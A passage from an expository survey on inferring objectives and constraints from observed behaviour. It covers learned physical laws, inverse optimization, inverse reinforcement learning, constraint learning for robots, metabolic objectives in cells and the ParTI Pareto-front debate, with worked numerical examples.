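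A simpler form of that freedom may explain most of this result. Their score squares the sum of Mq̈ and the remaining terms of the equation of motion, then adds up the squares. Shrinking the masses and the potential together reduces this score towards zero without changing the motion, which N was meant to prevent. Measured in the same way as the errors, the true mass matrix has a size between 2.2 and 2.6, so a program that returned zero for every mass would have an error of about 2.4. The learned masses had probably shrunk almost to zero. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin scored accelerations, from which the scale cancels, and recovered the same system's Lagrangian well.

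When Bhardwaj and Bajaj fixed the form of the potential and left only its two coefficients free, the mass error fell to 0.035. Even then, the motion cannot determine the common scale, so the starting values or some other feature of the training must have set it.

### Letting the program choose the theory

All these methods assume the action principle or something close to it. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) introduces a less restricted network called MASS. For each physical system, MASS learns a function S of position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 terms. Each term is the position, the velocity or a first derivative of S, either alone or multiplied by one or two matrices of second derivatives or their inverses. The Euler–Lagrange formula for the acceleration is one combination of these terms,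 and Hamilton's equation is another.

MASS used 42 terms with significant weights when trained on a single object on a spring, although the position alone would have been enough. Fu and colleagues then added a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, a spring with an object moving near the speed of light, and two invented variations on the last. They repeated the training with 1,000 random starting points. The number of significant terms fell as they added systems, but it was still above six with all six systems.

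To see which theory the networks had learned, they fitted S as c₁T + c₂V. They called a network Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, as in T + V, and Lagrangian if the signs differed. With just the spring, or the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks were Hamiltonian. With three or more systems, most were Lagrangian. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian formula also explained 97% of the variation in the network's internal terms, compared with 73% for the Hamiltonian formula.

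Much of this result, which Fu and colleagues sum up with the heading "Lagrangian is all you need", comes from their choice of coordinates. They acknowledge that they gave MASS velocities instead of momenta, and that Hamilton's equations cannot describe the later systems accurately in those coordinates. For the first three systems, velocity and momentum are the same when the mass is one, so both theories give correct accelerations. The early preference for T + V and the switch at the third system must therefore come from the way the networks train.

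They also report that networks with different starting points agree with one another, based on a strong correlation between the main patterns in their internal terms. For the simpler systems, that pattern is mostly the true acceleration, so any two networks that predict the motion well would agree on it, whatever theory they used.

### What the records must contain

Even the best of these programs needs to follow the same object over time. Suppose someone photographs a thousand identical weights on identical springs that started at random moments, and cannot tell which weight is which from one photograph to the next. The weights move, but the spread of their positions stays the same. Stiffer springs would produce the same spread, so no number of photographs can reveal the stiffness or the potential energy. If all the weights had started together, they would move as a group and the photographs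 would show the period.

Someone also has to choose the coordinates. Hills and colleagues described each pendulum by its angle, and told their genetic program which coordinates were angles so that it could use sines and cosines. A camera would more naturally record the bob's horizontal and vertical positions. The rod keeps the bob at a fixed distance from the pivot, so these two numbers are not independent. Hamzaogullari and Ozakin say that their network cannot handle such a constraint, and that redundant coordinates can make M impossible to invert. Another method works in horizontal and vertical coordinates, but its user has to state the constraints in advance.

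## Can an algorithm work out what a decision-maker wants and what limits it?

A driver goes to work by a road that costs 7, although another road costs only 5. The costs are an observer's estimates and might combine time, fuel and tolls. If the driver always takes the cheapest road, at least one estimate must be wrong. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, a paper that shares its title with the 2021 survey, looked for the smallest correction to the estimates that makes an observed choice optimal. With d₁ as the corrected cost of the chosen road and d₂ as that of the other, the problem is

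minimise |d₁ − 7| + |d₂ − 5|, subject to d₁ ≤ d₂.

The chosen road costs 7 and the other costs 5, so the costs must change by at least 2 in total to close the gap. Lowering the chosen road's cost to 5 does this, as does raising the other's to 7 or setting both to any value in between. These corrections are equally small, but they lead to different predictions if a third road opens at a cost of 6. The driver would switch to it if the first two roads cost 7, but not if they cost 5.

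Ahuja and Orlin's algorithm for routes lowers the cost of the chosen route and leaves all other costs unchanged. They also considered minimising the largest single correction instead of the total, and then the only answer is 6 for both roads. The driver's behaviour is the same in both versions, so the answer depends on how the observer measures corrections.

A real road network has too many routes to compare one by one, so Ahuja and Orlin give each junction i a number πᵢ, which acts as the remaining cost from there to the destination. A route is cheapest exactly when there are numbers for which every road from i to j costs at least πᵢ − πⱼ and every road on the route costs exactly that. These conditions are linear, so finding the smallest correction is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. Ahuja and Orlin proved that the smallest correction to any linear programme can also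 be found by solving a linear programme, with shadow prices in place of the junction numbers.

Geologists can apply the same method to earthquake waves, which take the quickest path through rock. They use the waves' arrival times to correct estimates of how fast waves cross each part of a region. A traffic planner can use the same mathematics to set tolls. The planner already knows the desired traffic pattern and looks for the smallest charges that would make drivers choose it.

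Without the observer's initial estimates, an algorithm could set every cost to zero, which would make any route optimal. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) considers someone who faces the same problem repeatedly, and points out that repeated observations of a uniquely optimal decision do not identify the objective. Seeing someone take the same road on a thousand mornings shows only that d₁ ≤ d₂, which the first morning already showed. The paper's method therefore reports the whole set of objectives that fit, instead of picking one.

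### Noisy decisions

The driver might also have taken the expensive road by mistake. When records contain mistakes, usually no single objective makes every decision optimal, so an algorithm has to minimise some measure of misfit. Two earlier methods minimised how far the recorded decisions fell short of being optimal. Aswani and colleagues proved that these methods converge to wrong answers, and blame the measure of misfit. They instead minimise the squared distance between the recorded decisions and those the model predicts.

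In one of their tests, a decision-maker sets a dial x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x. The signal u is known and varies between −1 and 1, and the unknown θ is 1. Since θ + u is never negative, the best setting is always −1, but each recorded setting contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the recorded setting is −0.5, the decision-maker appears to have lost 0.5(θ + u). A method that minimises apparent losses can therefore reduce them by choosing a smaller θ.

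Comparing predicted decisions with the recorded ones avoids this weakness. If θ were 0.5, the model would predict a setting of +1 whenever u fell below −0.5, far from nearly all the records. The average squared distance between predictions and records would be 2, compared with 1 for the true θ. With 1,000 records, the average error in θ was 0.0009 for the new method, and 0.478 and 0.817 for the two older ones.

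This accuracy takes a lot of computing. Aswani and colleagues proved that the problem with noise is NP-hard, so computing time probably becomes impractical on large problems. Their most accurate algorithm tries a grid of parameter values and is practical for up to about five parameters. Their method also needs enough data. When they deliberately fitted the wrong model, it predicted best with 1,000 records, but one of the older methods did better with 50 or fewer.

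The noise may also be in the decision-maker's objective instead of the recorded decisions. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) makes this point, and random utility models in economics assume noise of this kind.

Some users care less about what the decision-maker wanted than about improving on the observed decisions. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) looks for an objective whose solutions beat those decisions on every indicator. In five experiments with simulated and real data, its measure of misfit did this better than the usual measure in 14 of 15 comparisons. An objective chosen this way may be useful, but it is not evidence of anyone's preferences.

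### Rewards for sequences of actions

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave a linear programme for inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose we know someone's policy, the discount factor γ and the probabilities of moving between states. Let V(s) be the total expected reward from state s under that policy, which is a linear function of the unknown rewards R(s). The policy is optimal if, in every state, the observed action leads on average to a next state with at least as high a V as any other action does. Call the margin over the best alternative m(s). Many rewards satisfy m(s) ≥ 0, including zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell chose the one that solves

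maximise Σ m(s) − λ Σ |R(s)|, subject to m(s) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rₘₐₓ.

The first sum favours rewards under which every departure from the policy does much worse than the policy itself. The second favours simple rewards, and the user sets its weight, λ.

Suppose the worker who chooses each year between North and South, with γ = 0.9, gets a reward that depends only on the town. If the worker always chooses South, V is 10R(South) in South and R(North) + 9R(South) in North. The margin in both towns is R(South) − R(North), so we can infer from this behaviour only that South is at least as good as North. With λ = 1 and a cap of 1 on the size of rewards, the programme returns +1 for South and −1 for North, the most extreme values allowed. With λ = 3, it returns zero for both.

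Researchers in inverse optimisation have used the same conditions but chosen among the answers differently. The survey *Inverse Optimization* describes a 2010 method by Erkin and colleagues that picks the reward closest to a prior estimate, as Ahuja and Orlin did with costs. The survey adds that the two fields have developed in parallel with little exchange of ideas.

### Maximum entropy

Ng and Russell's programme assumes perfect choices. Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for noise in 2008 by applying Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule to whole routes. They describe each route ξ by a list of features f(ξ), such as its minutes and its number of left turns, and look for a distribution over routes with the same average features as the observed ones. Many distributions qualify. The one with the most entropy is

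P(ξ) = e^(θ·f(ξ))/Z, with Z = Σ e^(θ·f(ξ)).

This is the Gibbs distribution, with a route's reward θ·f in place of negative energy. The unknown weights θ say how much each feature counts. If f̄ is the average of the observed features, the average log-likelihood of the observed routes is

L(θ) = θ·f̄ − ln Z.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to θ is Σ P(ξ)f(ξ), the average of the features under the model. So the gradient of L is f̄ − Σ P(ξ)f(ξ), the observed average minus the expected one. The second derivative is minus the variance of the features, so it is never positive, and L has no false peaks where a search could get stuck.

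Suppose a driver takes a 20-minute road on eight days out of ten and a 30-minute road on the other two, for an observed average of 22 minutes. If θ, the weight on minutes, is 0, the model's average is 25 minutes. The gradient is therefore 22 − 25 = −3, so θ should become negative. The two averages match when θ = −0.139, which makes the shorter road four times as likely as the longer one.

With only 30 junctions and two choices at each, there are more than a billion routes, so the algorithm never lists them. It goes through these steps:

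1. Guess θ, which gives a reward r(s, a) for every action a in every state s.
2. Work backwards from the destination, where Z = 1, using Z(s) = Σ e^(r(s,a)) Z(s′), where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The probability of choosing a in s is then e^(r(s,a)) Z(s′)/Z(s).
3. Work forwards from the start with these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state, and add up the expected features.
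4. Move θ a little in the direction of the observed features minus the expected ones, and return to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

The formula is exact only if each action has just one possible outcome. Suppose an agent can do nothing or take a ticket with a 1% chance of winning 10 units of reward. If we multiply the probability of each outcome by e^reward and add the results for each action, the ticket gets a weight of about 221 and doing nothing gets 1, so the model predicts that the agent takes the ticket more than 99% of the time. This calculation assumes, in effect, that the agent can choose to win. Ziebart's later method, maximum causal entropy, weights actions by expected future reward. The ticket is worth 0.1 on average, so this method predicts that the agent takes it about 52% of the time.

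### When the model of the agent is wrong

All of these algorithms need a rule that links what a decision-maker wants to what they do, and no such rule describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the rule can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They suppose the algorithm has unlimited data and finds a reward that fits the data under its assumed rule, although the agent follows a different one. They ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, or, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

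They examined three rules:

| Assumed rule | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| Logit choice based on the best achievable future reward | Any pattern of mistakes, provided that the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

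The logit rule is the least sensitive to wrong assumptions. If an observer assumes half the true noise level, the inferred rewards are all half their true size, but their ranking is still correct. However, the condition that the agent usually does what is best excludes many of the cases people care about, such as someone who smokes every day while wanting to stop.

None of the three rules is reliable if the observer assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong probabilities of moving between states. Suppose the two towns are equally good and the worker, with γ = 0.9, chooses each half the time. An observer who assumes γ is 0.5 can fit these choices perfectly with a loan scheme like the earlier one, which pays 5 for moving to South and charges 5 for each further year there and 10 for leaving. But for the real worker, who is more patient, this scheme makes staying in North clearly the best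 policy.

Skalse and Abate suggest that a nearly correct discount factor will presumably give a nearly correct result, but they leave that case open. The example gives some reason to doubt their suggestion. If the observer assumes 0.89 instead of 0.9, the hidden penalty for each year in South is only 1% of the potential the observer has added to the reward, but the choices don't limit how large that potential can be. A method that prefers small rewards would keep the error small, but only because of that preference. Restricting the possible rewards in advance can also help. Skalse and Abate note that the problem disappears if only one transition between states can carry a reward.

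### Disliked or impossible?

The observer may also be wrong about which options are available, a problem that *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies. If the road that costs 5 is closed, the driver who takes the road that costs 7 is already choosing optimally, and the costs need no correction.

If a driver dislikes a road strongly enough, their trips look the same as if the road were closed. In the logit model with a noise level of 1, a penalty of 20 makes a road about 500 million times less likely to be chosen than an otherwise equal one, so no realistic record would include a trip on it. A reward of 30 for arriving by that road would distinguish the two cases, because a driver who merely dislikes it would almost certainly take it, while a driver who finds it closed could not.

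If we already know what a decision-maker wants, we can infer that some constraint ruled out every better option. Suppose a bakery earns 2 euros on a loaf and 1 on a cake, and makes 100 loaves and 50 cakes a day, for a profit of 250 euros. Its constraints must rule out every combination that earns more. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020) study problems like this, where the objective is known but the constraints are not. According to the survey, they simplify the problem by adding a constraint that profit cannot exceed its observed value, which guarantees that the observed decision is optimal.

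That constraint is valid for the observed prices but may not be one of the bakery's actual limits. Perhaps the oven holds 150 items of either kind and there is flour for only 100 loaves. If the profit on a cake rises to 3 euros, this bakery should switch to 150 cakes and no loaves, but the constraint on profit would allow 250 cakes. If the bakery also had only enough sugar for 1,000 cakes, that limit would affect neither decision, and no record of the bakery's output would reveal it.

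Learning constraints is also harder computationally than learning objectives. At an optimum, each shadow price multiplies the terms of its constraint, so if both are unknown, the equations contain products of unknowns. A search can then stop at an answer that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, say this is why most researchers learn only the objective. They instead learn the constraints for known linear objectives. Their method can reproduce decisions that jump when circumstances change slightly, and they tested it on simulated data and two problems from power systems.

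### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use Ziebart's formula to infer constraints when the reward is known. They look for the constraint that makes the observed routes most probable. Adding a constraint leaves the reward of every permitted route unchanged and affects only Z, the sum over all permitted routes. The best constraint therefore rules out the unobserved routes with the greatest total probability, without ruling out any observed route.

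Suppose the model gives three roads probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a driver never takes the 60% road in ten trips. Treating that road as closed makes each recorded trip 2.5 times as probable, and all ten together about 9,500 times as probable. If the driver had avoided only the 10% road, treating it as closed would have made the ten trips only 2.9 times as probable.

Because even 2.9 is more than 1, a program that simply maximises probability will forbid everything that does not appear in the data. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, each time choosing the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. Each constraint rules out one state, action or feature. The program stops when the next constraint would bring the predicted routes only slightly closer to the observed ones. This search does not always find the best set of constraints, but they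 prove that after two constraints it removes at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and that for any number of constraints the figure is at least about 63%.

The program was tested on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents moved from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 routes, it correctly found constraints on states, actions and features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because almost no agent heading for the bottom-right corner would make that move anyway. With fewer than ten routes and a very low threshold for adding constraints, its predictions matched the data closely, but many of the constraints it inferred did not exist.

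In their other test, Scobee and Sastry had sixteen volunteers walk across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares, and had already estimated the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The program correctly inferred that there was an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the blocked squares, but the ones it marked made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three squares that were not blocked.

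Comparing walks with and without the obstacle is a good way to separate preferences from constraints, because the preferences should be the same in both. But the comparison would not distinguish an obstacle from wet paint, which people can walk on but would rather not. The program also requires that nobody breaks a constraint. A single trip above the speed limit would make the program reject the limit, however many drivers obeyed it.

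In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) used causal entropy to extend the method to actions with uncertain outcomes. They estimated the person's tolerance for risk in the same calculation.

### Constraints for robots

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood, and its name has become a common label for this kind of problem. A robot arm or a drone moves through a continuous range of positions, so a program cannot test prohibitions one cell at a time. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that first learns a policy that maximises the known reward under the current guess at the constraint, then revises the guess to penalise whatever that policy does and the expert avoids. It repeats these steps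 until no candidate constraint can distinguish the learned policy from the expert.

The method learns one constraint from several tasks with different known rewards. An expert who has to reach many destinations shows that more of the space is safe, so the method is less likely to forbid everything the expert did not do.

The learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that it is instead a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, has not yet hit it, but will if its brakes can slow it by only 8 metres per second every second, because it needs 25 metres to stop. Careful drivers never get into that state, so a program that learns from them will forbid it. For a car with brakes half as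 strong, the forbidden zone at that speed is 50 metres deep. Although the wall is the same, a constraint learned from the first car could be unsafe for the second.

A constraint can't be inferred from demonstrations it never affected, but an experimenter can ask for new demonstrations that it would affect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates this. Its method fits a statistical model to the constraint, uses the conditions for an optimal path to learn where the constraint limited the demonstrated paths, and seeks informative new demonstrations. It needs no examples of unsafe behaviour, which matters for machines that could hurt someone. The researchers tested it on a simulated unicycle, a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables and a real robot arm with seven joints.

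### Learning from labelled cases

Constraint learning is a separate field that solves a different problem under a similar name. *Optimization with constraint learning* (Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog, 2024) surveys methods that fit a constraint to examples of acceptable and unacceptable cases, without assuming that anybody was optimising. The World Food Programme, for instance, wants the cheapest food baskets that contain enough of each nutrient. Recipients also have to find the food edible, and nobody has a formula for palatability. One can train a model on baskets that have been scored for palatability, then require the predicted score of any new basket to exceed a minimum.

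Such data include bad baskets, which observed decisions usually don't. However, obtaining labels can be costly or dangerous. In radiotherapy, another of their examples, the constraint is the probability of damaging healthy organs, and each data point is a patient. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) instead assumes that the observed behaviour was optimal.

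Optimising over a learned constraint carries a further risk, because a program that searches for the cheapest basket will tend to select combinations that the model wrongly classifies as edible. Fajemisin and colleagues describe a remedy that keeps the solution within the range of baskets in the data. A smaller and denser range makes the predictions more reliable but the best basket more expensive.

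### Objective and constraints together

If the observer knows neither the bakery's profits nor its limits, many combinations of the two can explain its output. For example, a bakery that can make at most 100 loaves and 50 cakes will make exactly that many as long as both are profitable. The survey describes a way to estimate the objective and some of the limits together for linear problems. At an optimum, each constraint is either exactly met or has a shadow price of zero, so the method uses a binary variable for each constraint to mark which condition holds and searches over their values. It picks the answer closest to prior estimates of the objective and the limits. The form of the constraints must be known, and only their limits can vary.

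Changing the circumstances helps, as it does when inferring objectives alone. When the profit on a cake rises from 1 to 3 euros, the bakery with the oven switches to 150 cakes, while the one with separate limits for loaves and cakes changes nothing. Observing several people with different aims can also help if they all face the same constraints.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) applies this idea to a mixture of demonstrations from different types of expert, without being told who produced which. Its method repeatedly sorts the demonstrations into groups, estimates the weights in each group's reward by maximum entropy, and infers the constraints that all the groups share. According to the paper, earlier methods that learned constraints and rewards together assumed that all the demonstrations came from one type of expert and that the expert's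 reward was already known.

Suppose some commuters want to arrive quickly, others like a view, and none of them ever takes the coast road. Their other choices imply that, if the road were open, the hurried commuters would take it on 1% of trips and the others on 70%. Twenty trips by hurried commuters would all miss an open road 82% of the time, so their avoidance of it is weak evidence that it is closed. The chance that twenty trips by the others would all miss an open road is about one in 30 billion. An observer who treated everyone as a single type would underestimate how unlikely the second group's behaviour would be if the road were open. The inference still depends on the reward including everything that matters to the commuters. If they all avoid the coast road because it smells of fish, and the reward leaves out the smell, the program will wrongly infer that the road is closed.

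## What are cells and animals optimising, judged from measurements?

Biologists cannot ask a bacterium what it is optimising, so they have to infer its objective from what it does. Metabolism is a good place to start because biologists know most of the chemical reactions in well-studied cells, and therefore many of the constraints.

### Objectives that depend on the conditions

Flux balance analysis needs an objective to make predictions, and modellers usually choose growth. Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007) compared growth with ten other objectives in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*. They used data from experiments with carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon that lets researchers work out the rates, or fluxes, of reactions inside the cell.

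Schuetz and colleagues' model had 98 reactions, but ten ratios were enough to determine the pattern of fluxes. Each ratio is the share of a substance that takes one of its possible routes. They tried every objective alone and with each of eight sets of extra constraints, 99 combinations in all, and measured how far the predicted ratios were from the real ones in six growth conditions.

No objective fitted all six growth conditions. When the cells had unlimited glucose, and oxygen or nitrate to respire with, the best objective was the yield of ATP divided by the sum of the squared fluxes, a proxy for getting a lot of energy from few enzymes. When glucose or ammonium was scarce, the best objectives were maximising ATP or growth per unit of glucose, and the earlier ratio was "basically useless" without extra constraints.

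Acetate accounts for much of the difference. With plenty of glucose and oxygen, *E. coli* excreted 58% of its acetyl-CoA, a metabolic intermediate, as acetate, although respiring it would have yielded more ATP. When glucose was scarce, it excreted none. Suppose that respiration again yields 30 units of ATP per unit of glucose and fermentation yields 2, and that the squared fluxes add up to 10 + 40x² when the cell respires a share x of its glucose and ferments the rest. The ATP yield is highest at x = 1. ATP divided by the sum of squared fluxes is 0.60 at x = 1 but 0.81 at x = 0.43, so a cell that maximises this ratio ferments more than half its glucose. It would ferment the same share however little glucose it had, because scaling all the fluxes down together does not change the best x.

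Schuetz and colleagues picked these objectives by their fit to the same six conditions, so their rule about which objective applies in plenty and which in scarcity still needs testing on other conditions. The fits without oxygen or nitrate are weak evidence, because all the main candidates matched the data there. The cell had few routes to choose from, and some of the measurements were imprecise. Extra constraints could also make a poor objective fit. Maximising growth reproduced the measured acetate production if they capped oxygen uptake at about half the rate that real cells reach.

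The review *Metabolic Objectives and Trade-Offs* (Lin, Khattar and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes another comparison, which reached a different answer. Knorr and colleagues estimated the probability of five candidate objectives for *E. coli* growing on succinate. The most probable was producing as little as possible of the molecules that carry high-energy electrons. Schuetz and colleagues had found this objective considerably worse than most of the others on unlimited glucose.

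### Estimating a cell's objective from its fluxes

Testing a list of candidate objectives cannot reveal one that nobody put on the list. *What do cells actually want?*, a commentary, calls the listed candidates "man-made" and contrasts them with objectives inferred from the cell's natural behaviour. Burgard and Maranas introduced ObjFind, an early inference method, in *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* (2003). It assumes that the cell maximises a weighted sum of its fluxes, Σ cⱼvⱼ, within the usual limits, and looks for weights that bring the predicted fluxes as close as possible to the measured ones. The weights add up to one, and a large weight means the data are consistent with the cell maximising that flux.

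Suppose we observe the cell from the earlier example, which respires 5 units of glucose and ferments 5 because it is short of oxygen. Let respiration have weight c in its objective and fermentation 1 − c. The observed behaviour is optimal for every c from 0.5 to 1. A cell that maximises ATP has c = 0.94, but c = 0.6 fits the observation equally well.

Adding a constraint would separate them. If respiring a unit of glucose takes four times as much enzyme as fermenting it, and each cell has only enough enzyme to respire 5 units, the cell with c = 0.94 will respire 5 units and ferment none. The cell with c = 0.6 will respire 3.3 units and ferment 6.7.

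Burgard and Maranas applied ObjFind to *E. coli* with and without oxygen. According to Lin and colleagues' review, the inferred weights were similar in the two conditions, although the fluxes differed. We would expect this if *E. coli* had the same objective in both, but it is only moderate evidence, since many sets of weights may fit each condition.

ObjFind can only put weights on reactions that the model already contains. *Predicting biological system objectives de novo from internal state measurements* (Gianchandani, Oberhardt and colleagues, 2008) introduced BOSS, which removes this limit by adding a new reaction to the network to represent the objective and inferring what that reaction should consume. In yeast, the objective BOSS inferred was the production of building blocks for new cells. Both methods can stop at a local optimum, which is better than nearby answers but may not be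 the best overall.

Inverse flux balance analysis avoids this problem. *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which uses linear programmes. It first finds the smallest adjustment to the noisy measurements that makes them optimal for some objective. Among the objectives that then fit, it selects those with small weights, and finally those with the fewest non-zero weights. In simulated cells whose true objective was known, it recovered growth in three culture conditions. However, the preference for few weights is a rule for choosing between objectives, and a real cell's objective may not follow it.

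### Hamster cells and embryos

Most cells in an adult animal seldom divide, so growth is a poor guess at what they optimise. Much of the recent work uses Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies grow to manufacture antibodies. *Inferring the Metabolic Objectives of Mammalian Cells via Inverse Modeling* (2025) reports that a new version of ObjFind consistently identified the activity of the enzyme that makes most of the cell's ATP as the main thing these cells maximise.

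*CellTarget* (Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the data can single out one objective. Its program adjusts the weights in the objective step by step, solving the whole metabolic model each time, until the predicted fluxes match the measured ones. It matched them for cells that make antibodies and cells that do not, both during growth and after growth had levelled off. But the fit was just as good whether the program could put weight on a few fluxes or on every reaction in the model, and the weights were different each time.

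Changing the model also changed the inferred objective. For the same antibody-producing cells, a model with 144 reactions gave high weights to growth, antibody production and glutamine uptake, while a much larger model put a large weight on glutamine alone. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the constraints determine the predictions more than the objective does. Their match between predicted and measured fluxes shows how well the model fits, not how well it predicts new data, because the program had used those measurements to set the weights.

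These methods need measured fluxes, which nobody has for most human cells. *Inferring metabolic objectives and trade-offs in single cells during embryogenesis* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCOOTI, a program that starts from gene activity and other molecular data instead. For each substance, it computes the fluxes of an imaginary cell that makes as much of that substance as possible. It then finds the mixture of these imaginary cells that best reproduces the fluxes estimated for the real cell, and treats the proportions as the real cell's objective.

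The University of Michigan's article about the project, *SCOOTI* (2025), reports that the program correctly identified the objectives of dividing cells, resting cells and cells at particular stages of division, as well as genes essential for those objectives. Identifying the genes is the harder test, because it concerns what happens when a cell loses one. The proportions carry real information, since they distinguish dividing cells from resting ones, but a regression of this kind returns a mixture for any cell, including one that maximises nothing.

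In early embryos, some cells appeared to favour growth and others the production of antioxidants such as glutathione, and the researchers found that no cell did both well. In the youngest embryos, the weights were spread over more substances than in later ones. To test whether these weights represent objectives, one could change the nutrients and see whether the old weights predict the new fluxes.

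### Specialists at the corners

Shoval and colleagues argued in 2012 that if cells or species divide their effort between tasks, measurements of them may reveal the tasks without any model of metabolism. For example, a finch's beak cannot be ideal both for cracking seeds and for picking up insects, so each species has to compromise.

Suppose that, on a graph of two traits, the best possible beak for seeds is point A at (0, 0) and the best for insects is point B at (10, 0). A beak at (4, 3) is 5 units from A and 6.7 from B. A beak at (4, 0), on the line between A and B, is 4 from A and 6 from B. If performance at each task depends only on the distance from the ideal, the second beak is better at both tasks, and selection should eliminate the first. After enough selection, only beaks on the line between A and B remain. Economists call these Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can improve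 one task without harming another.

With three tasks, the same argument gives a triangle with a specialist at each corner, and with four tasks a tetrahedron. An organism's position also shows how much each task matters to it. If performance falls with the square of the distance, at the same rate for both tasks, the best beak is the average of A and B weighted by the importance of each task, so a beak at (4, 0) belongs to a bird for which seeds count for 60% and insects for 40%.

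Sun and Zhang's *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference* lists six assumptions behind Pareto front inference, including that each task has a single best form, that performance declines with distance from that form, that the organisms have already reached their optimum, and that the sample covers a wide enough range of environments. The predicted shape of the data depends on these assumptions. For example, if one trait matters more for eating insects than for eating seeds, the best compromises between the two tasks generally lie on a curve rather than a straight line.

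In 2015 Shoval's group released ParTI, a program that looks for such shapes. It reduces the measurements to a few dimensions and fits a triangle or a similar shape. It then compares the fit with fits to shuffled data, made by randomly swapping each trait's values between organisms. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled sets fit as well, the program reports a significant result. The user then looks for features common near each corner to guess the tasks. Researchers have reported such shapes in ammonite shells, mammals' body mass and lifespan, and gene activity in tumours.

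### Triangles without optimisation

In 2021, Sun and Zhang tested ParTI on simulated data in which nothing was optimised. Each data set had 100 species evolving from common ancestors, with 100 traits that drifted at random. ParTI reported a significant shape in 75 of 100 such data sets, but in none when all the species were equally related. Related species resemble one another, so they form clumps in the data. Shuffling the data breaks up these clumps, which makes the unshuffled data look special by comparison. Looking for features at the corners did not reveal the error, because in 72 of the 75 cases every corner had features of its own, even though the simulated features had also evolved at random.

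Groups within a species have the same effect. Sun and Zhang simulated three human-like populations with little migration between them, and ParTI found a significant triangle more than 95% of the time, with one population at each corner.

The user's choices also affect the error rate. For 1,000 unrelated individuals with random traits, ParTI's error rate was an acceptable 4%. But when Sun and Zhang tried ten different cut-offs for discarding traits, which meant 40 tests, at least one test was significant in 81% of data sets. That is about what we would expect from 40 independent tests, each with a 4% error rate.

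Sun and Zhang also analysed gene activity in 1,484 strains of yeast, each missing one gene. Strains that have just lost a gene should not be optimal, yet ParTI found a triangle with plausible tasks at its corners, including protein synthesis. It found nearly the same triangle in repeated measurements of ordinary yeast. They concluded that biologists should treat almost all the shapes reported so far as false until better methods confirm them.

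Adler, Tendler and colleagues, the group behind ParTI, call the criticisms "baseless" in their reply, *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. They introduced a stricter test, SibSwap, which swaps trait values only between sister species to preserve most of the effect of ancestry. The triangles for ammonites (P = 0.012) and mammals (P = 0.024) were still significant under this test, which also rejected false triangles in simulated evolution. A rival test by Mikami and Iwasaki had found neither triangle significant, but Adler and colleagues showed that it produces impossible trait values, and that the triangles it generated for ammonites were on average 13 times larger than the real one.

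They answer that every analysis of biological data requires choosing cut-offs, and that their group published only results that did not depend on those choices. They suggest that the repeated yeast cultures grew in slightly different conditions and adjusted to them, so the triangle may reflect real adaptation. When they analysed only the 703 strains in which losing the gene had clearly changed gene activity, they found no triangle (P = 0.64).

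SibSwap resolves the objection about ancestry for the two data sets where it matters most, so Sun and Zhang are too sweeping in dismissing nearly every result. But the yeast explanation raises a problem for ParTI, because if small differences between cultures can produce a significant triangle, the corners may reflect the laboratory's routine instead of the organism's tasks.

The strongest biological evidence is that ammonites refilled the same triangle twice, each time after a mass extinction had left only a few kinds alive. Ancestry doesn't easily explain this, but a limit on which shells can grow still could. In that case, the triangle's edges would be constraints and its corners would not be the best shapes for any task. To show that forms at a corner are specialists, researchers have to measure their performance. Adler and colleagues mention one such test, in which a type of cell near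 one corner made a protein complex that displays fragments to the immune system, as its position had suggested.

Schäfer, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) released *ParTIpy*, a version of the method that can analyse a million cells in under two minutes by fitting the shape to a tenth of them. It offers several ways to choose the number of corners, but it assumes, without testing, that the cells are Pareto optimal.

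### What does an arm minimise?

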